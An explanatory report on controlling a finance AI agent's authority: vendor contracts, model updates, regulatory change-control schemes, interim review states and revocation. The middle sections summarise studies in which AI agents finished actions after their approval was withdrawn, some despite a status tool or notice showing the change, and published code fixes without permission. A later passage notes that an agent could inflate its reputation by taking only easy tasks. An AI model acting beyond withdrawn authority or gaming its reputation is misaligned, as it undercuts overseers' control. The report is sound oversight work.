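Suppose the accounts-payable agent logs in to a supplier's customer portal to download invoices, and the supplier then bans AI agents from the portal. The company still wants the agent to use it, and the login still works. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has led to the first US federal appeals court ruling on this kind of question.

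Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the browser runs on the user's computer, and when the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar California law. A 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, seemed to favour Amazon. In that case, between Facebook and Power Ventures, the court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have voluntarily shared their passwords, according to a summary on Mondaq. In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity's agent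 from Amazon's site while the case continued.

On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers had never entered Amazon's. Amazon sent its pages to the user's browser, and the screenshots went to Perplexity separately. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser function that fills in an address. Amazon replied that the assistant was more than a passive function because Perplexity's servers sent it navigation instructions, so the assistant's actions should count as Perplexity's.

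On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and lifted the ban. The court reasoned that it was "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either law. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the court decided this on the facts presented, and Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) reports that the judges noted limits to their holding.

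On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

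The August ruling helps companies that build agents more than companies that use them. If the user is the one who accesses the website, the accounts-payable company is accessing the supplier's portal and has to ask whether it has permission to use an agent there. The ruling concerned claims against Perplexity under two computer-access laws. It didn't establish that a customer may ignore a website's ban, or that doing so can't breach the customer's contract with the site.

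A website's owner can also enforce a ban without going to court. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse AI from its store in September. A supplier could close the company's account, and then neither the agent nor a clerk could download invoices.

The company should therefore remove the portal from the agent's active authority on the day the ban takes effect, and ask the supplier either for written permission or to send invoices by email. If a court ruling forbids something the agent does, the company should narrow the agent's authority at once, but if a ruling appears to allow more, it should review that authority again before expanding it, particularly while the lawsuit is still running.

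### The clauses that matter

The contract with the vendor determines how much the company learns about a change and what it can do in response. Published retirement periods help, but a vendor can revise them, and they don't cover every way a model can change. The table lists six clauses the company could ask for.

| Clause | What it should contain | What may happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
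| Notice of model change | The new snapshot's name and the date of the switch | The company discovers the change from its own tests |
| Right to test first | Access to both models during the notice period | Staff first see the new model when it pays real invoices |
| Right to refuse or leave | The old snapshot until a fixed date, or an exit without a penalty | The company must accept the new model or pay for a service it can't use |
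| Data use | No training on the company's invoices, and notice of new subcontractors | Test invoices leak into a later model, or data goes to an unknown firm |
| Incident notice | A deadline and a named address, covering serious incidents at other customers | The company hears of a relevant breach from the news |
| Permitted uses | Explicit permission for payments, and notice of new restrictions | The vendor's revised terms forbid the agent's main task |

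The first clause needs to define "change" carefully, because a model can change while its snapshot name stays the same. The company might propose that "the vendor will give 30 days' notice before any change to the model, its precision, its system prompt or its routing that could affect the customer's results." The vendor will probably object to "could affect", since almost any change could. A workable compromise might list the changes that always need notice and leave small software fixes to a public changelog.

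Public buyers have written some of these terms into their rules. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, tells federal agencies to write contracts that bar vendors from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without explicit consent. Such a term would also keep the accounts-payable company's test invoices out of the vendor's training data.

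A small company may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still check them for these six points and compensate for what is missing. If the contract gives no right to notice of model changes, the company can run its nightly probes more carefully and set an earlier end date for the approval. If the terms don't clearly permit automated payments, the company should get a written answer before the agent makes any.

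Insurance contracts belong in the record as well. Suppose the finance director accepted the 5,000-euro payment limit because a policy covered fraud losses beyond the first 10,000 euros. When the policy renews on 1 January, the insurer excludes payments by AI agents. The agent is no more likely to pay a fraudster than it was in December, but the company would now bear the whole loss if it did. Before the old policy runs out, the director should decide whether to accept the larger risk.

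### Losing a model because a supplier changed hands

Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers choose among models from several vendors. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company behind Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to the tool, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It would not provide future models in the meantime.

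OpenAI's custom contract gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of control, meaning a change in who owns the other company. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It pointed to a contract that Twitter had broken after Elon Musk bought the company, and to Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX.

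The notice period was 76 days, the maximum under the contract. Companies whose coding agents used OpenAI's models through Cursor weren't parties to that contract and may never have seen the clause, and nothing about their agents had changed. The effect was limited. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put the share of customers served by OpenAI at 5%.

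An affected company had at least three options, and each called for a different review. It could choose another vendor's model in Cursor, but its test results would no longer apply. It could move the agent to another tool, which would change much more. Or it could keep the same OpenAI model by connecting its own account at standard prices, as described in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Most of the evidence about the model would still apply, but the company would have a new contract with OpenAI and a new credential to protect.

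Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended access without giving a new end date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced an agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and adds its more capable Astra models.

A company that let its agent's authority lapse on 12 November would have lost some working time unnecessarily, but it couldn't have known that in advance. After the extension, it could have renewed the authority for 30 days at a time, since OpenAI might have announced a new cutoff at any moment. The December agreement also needed review. Approval for an older OpenAI model doesn't extend to Astra just because both appear in the same menu.

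The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the new agreement also includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. The companies have published few details. A deployer that trains its own model on code the agent writes should check whether this is still allowed.

### When a vendor drops a published pledge

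Some approvals rest on promises that aren't in any contract. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing serious risks from its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

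The revision did not change any model that customers were using, and it is unclear whether any customer had relied on the pledge. But suppose the accounts-payable company's record contained the sentence "The vendor will not develop a more dangerous model without adequate safeguards, so we test new versions only briefly." The new policy removes the reason for the short test. The current agent can keep its authority because the evidence about it still applies, while the company plans a fuller test for the next model.

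The company could ask the vendor to write such a pledge into the contract. A large customer might get a promise of notice when the policy changes, but a vendor is unlikely to let individual customers decide whether it may develop its next model. A pledge that the vendor can revise on its own is useful background, but it shouldn't replace a test.

### Long notice and fast security fixes

Customers have good reasons to want several months' notice of a new model. Besides testing it, they may have to inform workers or update an impact assessment, and a company with dozens of agents can't do all this in a week.

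Vendors have a strong argument against requiring advance notice of every change, because customers remain exposed to an old version's weaknesses until they move to the corrected one. Detailed notice may also tell attackers what to try, and keeping old versions running takes computing capacity.

Suppose the company receives ten forged invoices a month. The old model pays one in ten of them and the corrected model pays one in fifty. Waiting three months for the corrected model would add an average of 30 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 2.4 payments on forged invoices, or 12,000 euros at 5,000 euros each.

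If the vendor switches at once instead, the company can have clerks release all payments while it tests the corrected model. At 200 payments a day and one minute each, this would take the clerks about 33 hours over two weeks. In this example, accepting the fix immediately and narrowing the agent's authority for two weeks is much less burdensome than insisting on three months' notice. The company still needs the tests because the result would be different if the fix made some other fault more common.

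A contract can require long notice for ordinary updates and same-day notice for security fixes. The vendor should have to describe an urgent change within a few days and keep the old snapshot available for testing on stored invoices, away from live payments. Without such conditions, a vendor could avoid the notice period by labeling a general update as a security fix. The two may be hard to separate, because one new model can be both.

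The compromise also assumes the company has clerks who can take over for two weeks. A company that no longer employs anyone who can check invoices would have to choose between using an untested model and leaving suppliers unpaid, so long notice matters much more to it.

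## From trigger to decision: which changes need a full review, and what the agent may do meanwhile

In a single week, the accounts-payable agent might save 50 supplier notes, get a bug fix for its invoice reader and move to a new model snapshot, and the bank might announce new terms. A company that fully reviewed the agent after each change would have little time left to use it. The company needs a quick way to decide whether a change needs no action, a short check or a full review.

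Three questions can do most of the sorting:

1. Does the change affect anything that the approval relied on? If not, staff log it and take no action. A supplier's new phone number is an example.
2. Could the change let the agent do something new, weaken a limit outside the agent, make test results inapplicable, or make part of the work unlawful or a breach of contract? If it could, or if nobody knows, the company carries out a full review.
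3. Does the change affect the approval only in some smaller way? Then a short check is enough. After the bug fix, staff could confirm that the invoice reader's input fields are the same and rerun 50 old invoices.

A full review doesn't have to include every kind of check. The bank's new terms require legal advice but no new test runs. The new snapshot has to be tested, probably without involving a lawyer.

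### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and some later modifications need a new application. This is awkward for makers of AI devices, who may want to retrain their models regularly. A maker can therefore include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing future changes. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

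The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts. FDA's 2024 version names and explains them:

- **Description of Modifications:** the specific changes that the maker plans.
- **Modification Protocol:** how the maker will develop, test and release them. It covers the handling of data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
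- **Impact Assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new cameras, provided that the software still finds at least 90% of the melanomas in a fixed test set. If a retrained version finds 88%, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also can't use the plan to add treatment recommendations, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

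Changes outside an authorised plan still need FDA review, as StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* points out. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a modification needs a new application. The guidance isn't binding, so makers may take another approach that satisfies the law.

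### How FedRAMP sorts changes to cloud services

FedRAMP is the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. It used to make providers request permission for significant changes, which gave them a reason to build separate government versions of their services. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could notify their government customers instead of requesting permission.

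FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) contains the current rules, which date from June 2026. Providers could adopt them from July, and services already certified must follow them from January 2027, with a grace period. A provider first decides whether a change is significant and, if so, assigns it to one of four classes.

| Class | Example | What the provider does |
| --- | --- | --- |
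| Routine recurring | Normal patches; new access tokens | Sends no formal notice |
| Adaptive | An update that is known to break existing functions; a new model in an approved AI service, if no new service receives federal customer data | Notifies customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI feature that trains on federal customer data | Announces its initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and its final plans at least 10; reports within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 of completing verification |
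| Change of certification class | The whole service moves to another class | Gets a new assessment |

A significant change that fits none of the other classes is treated as "adaptive" by default. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change immediately, but it must supply the notices and complete the assessment afterwards. Providers must record how they classified each change, and each notice must name the approver. If a provider is under a formal corrective action plan, FedRAMP can again require it to get advance approval.

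A deployer could copy that last rule. If a vendor labels a general model update as a security fix, the deployer can stop using the short check for that vendor's updates.

### Approving routine model updates in advance

The accounts-payable company could write a change plan for new snapshots, which the finance director would sign as part of the authorisation:

- **Covered changes:** a newer snapshot of the same model from the same vendor. The agent's tools, instructions, limits and types of invoice stay the same.
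- **Protocol:** staff run the 600 test tasks on the new snapshot. It passes if it takes no more than 10 out-of-scope actions and no kind of action that the old snapshot never took. It then runs beside the old one for two weeks without paying anyone.
- **Impact:** a worse snapshot could pay the wrong supplier. The payment system caps each payment at 5,000 euros, and staff can switch back to the old snapshot until the vendor retires it.

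The plan amounts to a transition envelope with a test. If the snapshot passes, staff make the switch and inform the director. If it fails, or if the change isn't on the list, the director has to decide.

The pass mark determines what the plan can catch. With a limit of 10 failures in 600 tasks, a snapshot with a true failure rate of 1% would fail by chance about 4% of the time. A snapshot with a 3% rate would pass about 3% of the time, but one with a 2% rate would pass about a third of the time. If the director considers 2% unacceptable, the company needs more tasks or a stricter mark.

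### Where the comparison fails

A device maker can describe a change in advance because it makes the change itself. The accounts-payable company knows only that its vendor has released a new snapshot, not what the vendor altered, so its plan has to rely much more on tests.

Those tests are also harder to design for a general-purpose agent than for software that flags moles, which has one kind of output and whose maker can count the mistakes. An agent may find a new use for an old tool, as in the example of the command that edits the supplier file. The condition about new kinds of action helps only if the new action occurs during the tests.

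The FDA also reviews a maker's plan from outside, whereas a company judges its own. The team that wants the new model shouldn't both set the pass mark and decide whether the model has met it.

FedRAMP's scheme has a different weakness for this purpose. Its AI examples depend mainly on what happens to federal customers' data, and much less on what a model can do with its tools. Adding a model to an approved service can therefore count as an adaptive change, for which notice can come up to 10 business days afterward. That may be reasonable for an assistant that only answers questions, but an agent making 200 payments a day could make 2,000 with the new model before the notice arrived.

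Advance approval works best where the surrounding system limits the damage any model could do. The accounts-payable agent is a fair candidate once its login can't edit the supplier file. A coding agent with open internet access and permission to publish software is a poor candidate, because little else would limit the damage if the tests missed a problem.

### Singapore's advice on monitoring after release

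In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, written specifically for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends testing agents before deployment for accuracy, policy compliance and tool use, then releasing them gradually and monitoring them continuously. It also recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether that oversight still works.

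IMDA published version 1.5 of its agentic AI governance framework on 20 May 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the update recommends robust change management so that small modifications don't cascade into larger effects as a system becomes more complex. It also helps organisations choose technical controls for each stage from design to deployment. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the update includes new guidance on monitoring agents that interact with outside tools and services, and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

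The concern about small modifications applies to the accounts-payable agent. A bug fix to its invoice reader may need only a short check, but ten such fixes in a year could together change how it reads bank details. The company could therefore run the full set of test tasks after every tenth short check, even if each fix looked harmless.

### What the agent may do during the review

A full review may take days or weeks, and the company has five main choices for what the agent does in the meantime.

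| Interim state | What the accounts-payable agent does | When it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Works as before | The possible loss is small and the company could recover it |
| Continue with closer monitoring | Pays invoices while clerks check half of the payments instead of a tenth | There are weak signs of a decline, and mistakes are cheap to correct |
| Human approval | Prepares payments for a clerk to release | A mistake could be costly, but a clerk can recognise it |
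| Read-only | Reads and matches invoices but prepares no payments | Staff can't rely on the payments it prepares |
| Suspend | Does nothing, and its login no longer works | An attacker may control it, or it has worked around its limits |

Even a read-only agent can do harm if it can send what it reads to someone else. If the company suspects an attack, it should suspend the agent rather than limit it to read-only access.

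The first consideration should usually be whether the agent's actions can be reversed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents in which a failure in a reversible task may lead to automatic reassignment, but a failure in an irreversible and critical one must lead to immediate termination or escalation to a person. Some actions can be made easier to reverse. For example, if the company holds every payment for 24 hours before the bank sends it, a clerk who finds a mistake the next morning can still cancel the payment.

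The company can then compare the possible loss with the cost of stopping. Human approval is worth its cost when:

p > C / (d × L)

Here p is the chance that the agent has a serious fault, C is the cost of having clerks approve its payments, L is the loss the fault would cause during the review, and d is the share of that loss the clerks would prevent.

Suppose the review takes five working days, and clerks approve the agent's 200 payments a day in the meantime. At one minute per payment, this takes about 17 hours and costs about 670 euros at 40 euros an hour. If a fault would cost 20,000 euros and the clerks would prevent 80% of that loss, approval is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above about 4%. If the agent could lose 1 million euros, that threshold drops to about 0.08%.

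The director can't know p precisely, because the review is meant to find it out. For large losses this hardly matters, since even a very small chance justifies the clerks' time. It matters more for modest losses, where guesses of 2% and 6% would lead to different decisions.

The cost of stopping an agent also depends on whether anyone can still do the work. Baker McKenzie notes that version 1.5 discusses the loss of the basic knowledge needed to carry out critical processes manually when agents are unavailable. If a company's clerks hadn't processed an invoice for two years, suspending the agent would cost much more than their wages. The company could keep them in practice by having them handle all the invoices for one day each quarter.

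Tomašev and colleagues point out that urgent cases need responses planned in advance. When the company grants the authority, it should therefore choose an interim state for each kind of trigger. The clerk on duty on a Friday evening can then apply that state without finding the director first.

### Whether authority should lapse or continue

Suppose the finance director leaves and nobody carries out the review due on 1 September. If the agent's authority continues until someone withdraws it, the agent keeps paying invoices under an approval that nobody has rechecked. If its authority lapses unless renewed, payments stop and suppliers soon complain.

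Letting an agent's authority lapse when a review is missed causes more disruption than letting it continue, but the company notices the missed review within days, when it might otherwise not notice for a year. A lapse also limits how long an agent can keep working after the people responsible for it have lost track of it. The company can give the agent a login that expires after 30 days unless someone outside the agent's team renews it.

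The main objection is that expiry dates require many renewals. A company with 40 agents and a 90-day limit would have to renew about 160 approvals a year. The official would probably start signing without reading, and the expiry date would then offer very little protection. A short expiry can also give a false sense of security, because a new model introduced on the second day of a 30-day approval still needs its own review.

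For some agents, letting authority lapse is more dangerous than letting it continue past a missed review. If an agent blocks suspicious logins, an overnight lapse could leave the company open to attack. The agent should keep its authority while the system repeatedly alerts someone that the review is overdue, or a person should take over before the authority expires.

Tomašev and colleagues similarly distinguish by risk. They would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but in high-stakes fields they would grant access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends. The accounts-payable company could have the agent's authority to read invoices expire after a year and its authority to pay them expire every month.

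### When authority changes in the middle of a task

An agent may check its permission, prepare an action and carry it out several steps later. If someone withdraws the permission in between, the agent may never find out. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested five models in this situation.

The study used 18 artificial tasks in which an agent had to make a lasting change to a service, such as a ticket system. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent had begun, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent got no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Each model faced two such changes per task, which gave 36 runs per model for each kind of signal.

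The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an action it was no longer authorised to take. Nothing outside the agent checked its authority in these runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
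| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.

The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol because the model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet did so in 12 and Qwen in none. A notice worked better, but it has to arrive before the model requests the final action. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had requested the preparation and the final action together, before any notice could reach it.

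In the runs without a signal, the agents' ordinary tools couldn't reveal a withdrawn approval, so an agent that completed a task whose approval had been withdrawn acted without authority but didn't necessarily ignore its instructions. Where those tools could have revealed the change, Sol still went ahead in 8 of 14 runs and Gemma in 13. The study ran each artificial task only once under each condition, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real company.

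Santos-Grueiro also gave agents real software bugs to fix and revoked their permission to publish the result. Without a check on the permission itself, Sol, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 fixes to the live system. The code passed its tests each time, so a company that judged the agents only by the quality of their fixes would have missed that they published without permission.

When the publishing service checked the permission at the moment of publication, it blocked all 12 attempts. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test system it had separate permission to use, as instructed. The check doesn't have to slow the agent noticeably, since in a separate measurement it added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

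Human approval can go out of date in the same way. LangChain, a software framework for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In the study's tests, the ticket's owner changed the facts during that pause, and the unmodified framework carried out all 28 approved changes without checking again. If someone changes a supplier's account number after a clerk approves a payment, the payment system must reject the old approval.

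### What it takes to stop work already under way

Suppose the agent schedules 30 invoice payments for Friday, and the director suspends the agent on Thursday. The agent stops and its login no longer works, but the bank already has the instructions and will make the payments.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyses how an agent's access or work can continue after an attempt to stop it. A system may confirm that it has cancelled a task when it has only accepted the request to cancel. Revoking one credential may leave others that the agent used it to create. Ending the agent's process doesn't stop a job it has handed to another service.

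In general terms, complete revocation requires the company to:

- stop issuing any new access under the old permission;
- block the permission at every system that could still carry out an action, such as the bank and the accounting system;
- find all the work that depends on it, including queued payments, scheduled jobs, extra logins and tasks passed to other agents;
- cancel each item, confirm that it finished before the block, or move it to another permission that is still valid;
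- account for messages that one system has sent and another hasn't yet received.

The last step is easy to miss because the accounting system may show an empty queue just after sending a payment file, and the bank may show nothing received just before the file arrives. Both records are correct, but the payments still go through.

Zhu and Wang also warn against cancelling too much of an agent's authority. If the treasury department has separately authorised the same agent to prepare cash forecasts, the agent can continue that work under the treasury's permission, but it must not use that permission to finish the suspended payments.

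Their method has three possible results: the old permission can no longer cause actions, it still can, or the answer is unknown. If the bank doesn't reply, the result stays unknown however long the company waits. In their small test suite, an already scheduled action went through in three runs that relied on cancellation alone or only stopped new access. The receiving system rejected the action in all four runs where it also enforced a block. The suite used no real outside providers, so it shows how the method works but not how well a particular bank would cooperate.

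Even fully revoking the agent's authority doesn't recover money that has already been paid out. The director should therefore treat Thursday's suspension as a first step and ask the bank to confirm in writing that it has cancelled Friday's payments.

### Who decides, and what restores authority

Software or any clerk should be able to narrow the agent's authority at once. If they do so by mistake, the company loses some time and can soon restore it, whereas widening it by mistake could send money to a fraudster.

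Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic cut-offs for this purpose. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring flags suspicious behaviour, the cut-off cancels its access and that of any agents it has delegated work to. They also propose waiting periods to stop a system from repeatedly reassigning the same task. The accounts-payable company could likewise keep a reduced limit in place for at least a week instead of raising and lowering it every day.

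Outsiders can exploit automatic narrowing of the agent's authority. If three suspicious invoices suspend the agent, anyone can stop the company's payments by emailing three such invoices. The automatic response should therefore first restrict the agent only for the supplier or type of invoice concerned, and suspend it entirely only if the problem seems to lie in the agent itself.

Widening needs evidence from people or systems that the agent can't control, because a run of small, correct payments proves little if a fraudster is behind them. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. The evidence should also address the reason for the cut:

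- After an incident, staff need to know the cause and try to make the corrected agent fail again, as OpenAI did before it resumed training in October.
- After a model change, they need test results for the new model.
- After a test loses its value, they need results from a better test.
- After a legal or contractual ban, they need a change in the rule or written permission.

The financial controller can restore authority up to the existing ceiling if the evidence meets conditions the director set beforehand. The director decides all other cases. As in NIST's scheme, the team that runs the agent can collect the evidence but doesn't make the decision.

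### False alarms, habitual approval and alarms that never go off

Each false alarm takes time and makes people less likely to take the next one seriously. The company should record what every alarm led to. If 19 of the last 20 alarms of one kind led to no change, staff can try replacing the full review with a short check for that kind, but they should first look at the one that did. If that review prevented a 50,000-euro loss, the other 19 may have been worth the trouble.

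Reviewers who approve by habit are harder to notice. Tomašev and colleagues observe that checking long records and switching between tasks tire people and make them miss errors. Baker McKenzie reports that the Singapore update suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. A clerk who releases 200 payments in ten minutes spends three seconds on each and almost certainly isn't comparing them with the invoices.

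A low override rate is more ambiguous, since the agent may have made no mistakes. The company can test whether the clerk catches faulty payments by adding ten to the queue each month and blocking the actual transfers. If the clerk releases seven of them, d in the formula above would be 0.3 instead of the 0.8 the director assumed, and the company might do better to suspend payments or lower the limit.

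The opposite problem is an alarm set too high. An agent that handles 1,000 payments a week with a 1% failure rate produces about ten failures a week. If its team sets the alarm at 50, the failure rate has to rise fivefold before it triggers a review. The team has a motive to set it high, because reviews interrupt its work.

The director should therefore approve the alarm levels along with the agent's authority, and any later increase in those levels should count as a change to the safeguards. Once or twice a year, staff can enter invented failures into a copy of the log to see whether the alarm goes off, someone responds and the login stops working. Someone outside the team can also reread a sample of the changes staff logged as needing no action. FedRAMP requires records of how providers classify changes, which makes the same kind of check possible.

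### Four triggers for the accounts-payable agent

The table follows one trigger of each kind from the first response to the decision.

| Trigger | Sorting | Interim state | Evidence | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident: the agent tries to pay an invoice twice, for the second time in a month | Full review, because the near miss has recurred | Suspend payments and cancel any in the queue | Staff find that the agent's login can pay closed invoices; after they fix this, the payment system rejects 50 attempts to do so | Restore the 5,000-euro limit for open invoices only |
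| Model update: a new snapshot splits an 8,000-euro invoice into two payments in the tests | Full review, because the old snapshot never did this | The old snapshot keeps paying; the new one runs beside it without paying | With a 5,000-euro limit per invoice in place, the new snapshot passes all the test conditions | Switch to the new snapshot and keep the limit per invoice |
| Evaluation: a third of the invoices are now Polish, but the test set contains none | Full review, limited to Polish invoices | Clerks handle Polish invoices; the agent pays the rest | The agent handles 300 Polish test invoices without a failure | Let it pay Polish invoices up to 1,000 euros |
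| Contract: from 1 May, the bank forbids payments by AI agents | Full review of the payment authority | Continue until 30 April, when the payment login expires | The bank refuses to grant an exception | Withdraw the authority to pay; from 1 May, the agent prepares payments and clerks release them, as the bank's terms allow |

If two triggers overlap, the stricter interim state applies until the company has dealt with both. Suppose the second duplicate payment happens on 20 April and the company fixes the cause by 27 April. The agent can start paying again, but only for the three days before its login expires. The director might reasonably decide that restarting the agent for three days isn't worth the trouble and have the clerks take over at once.
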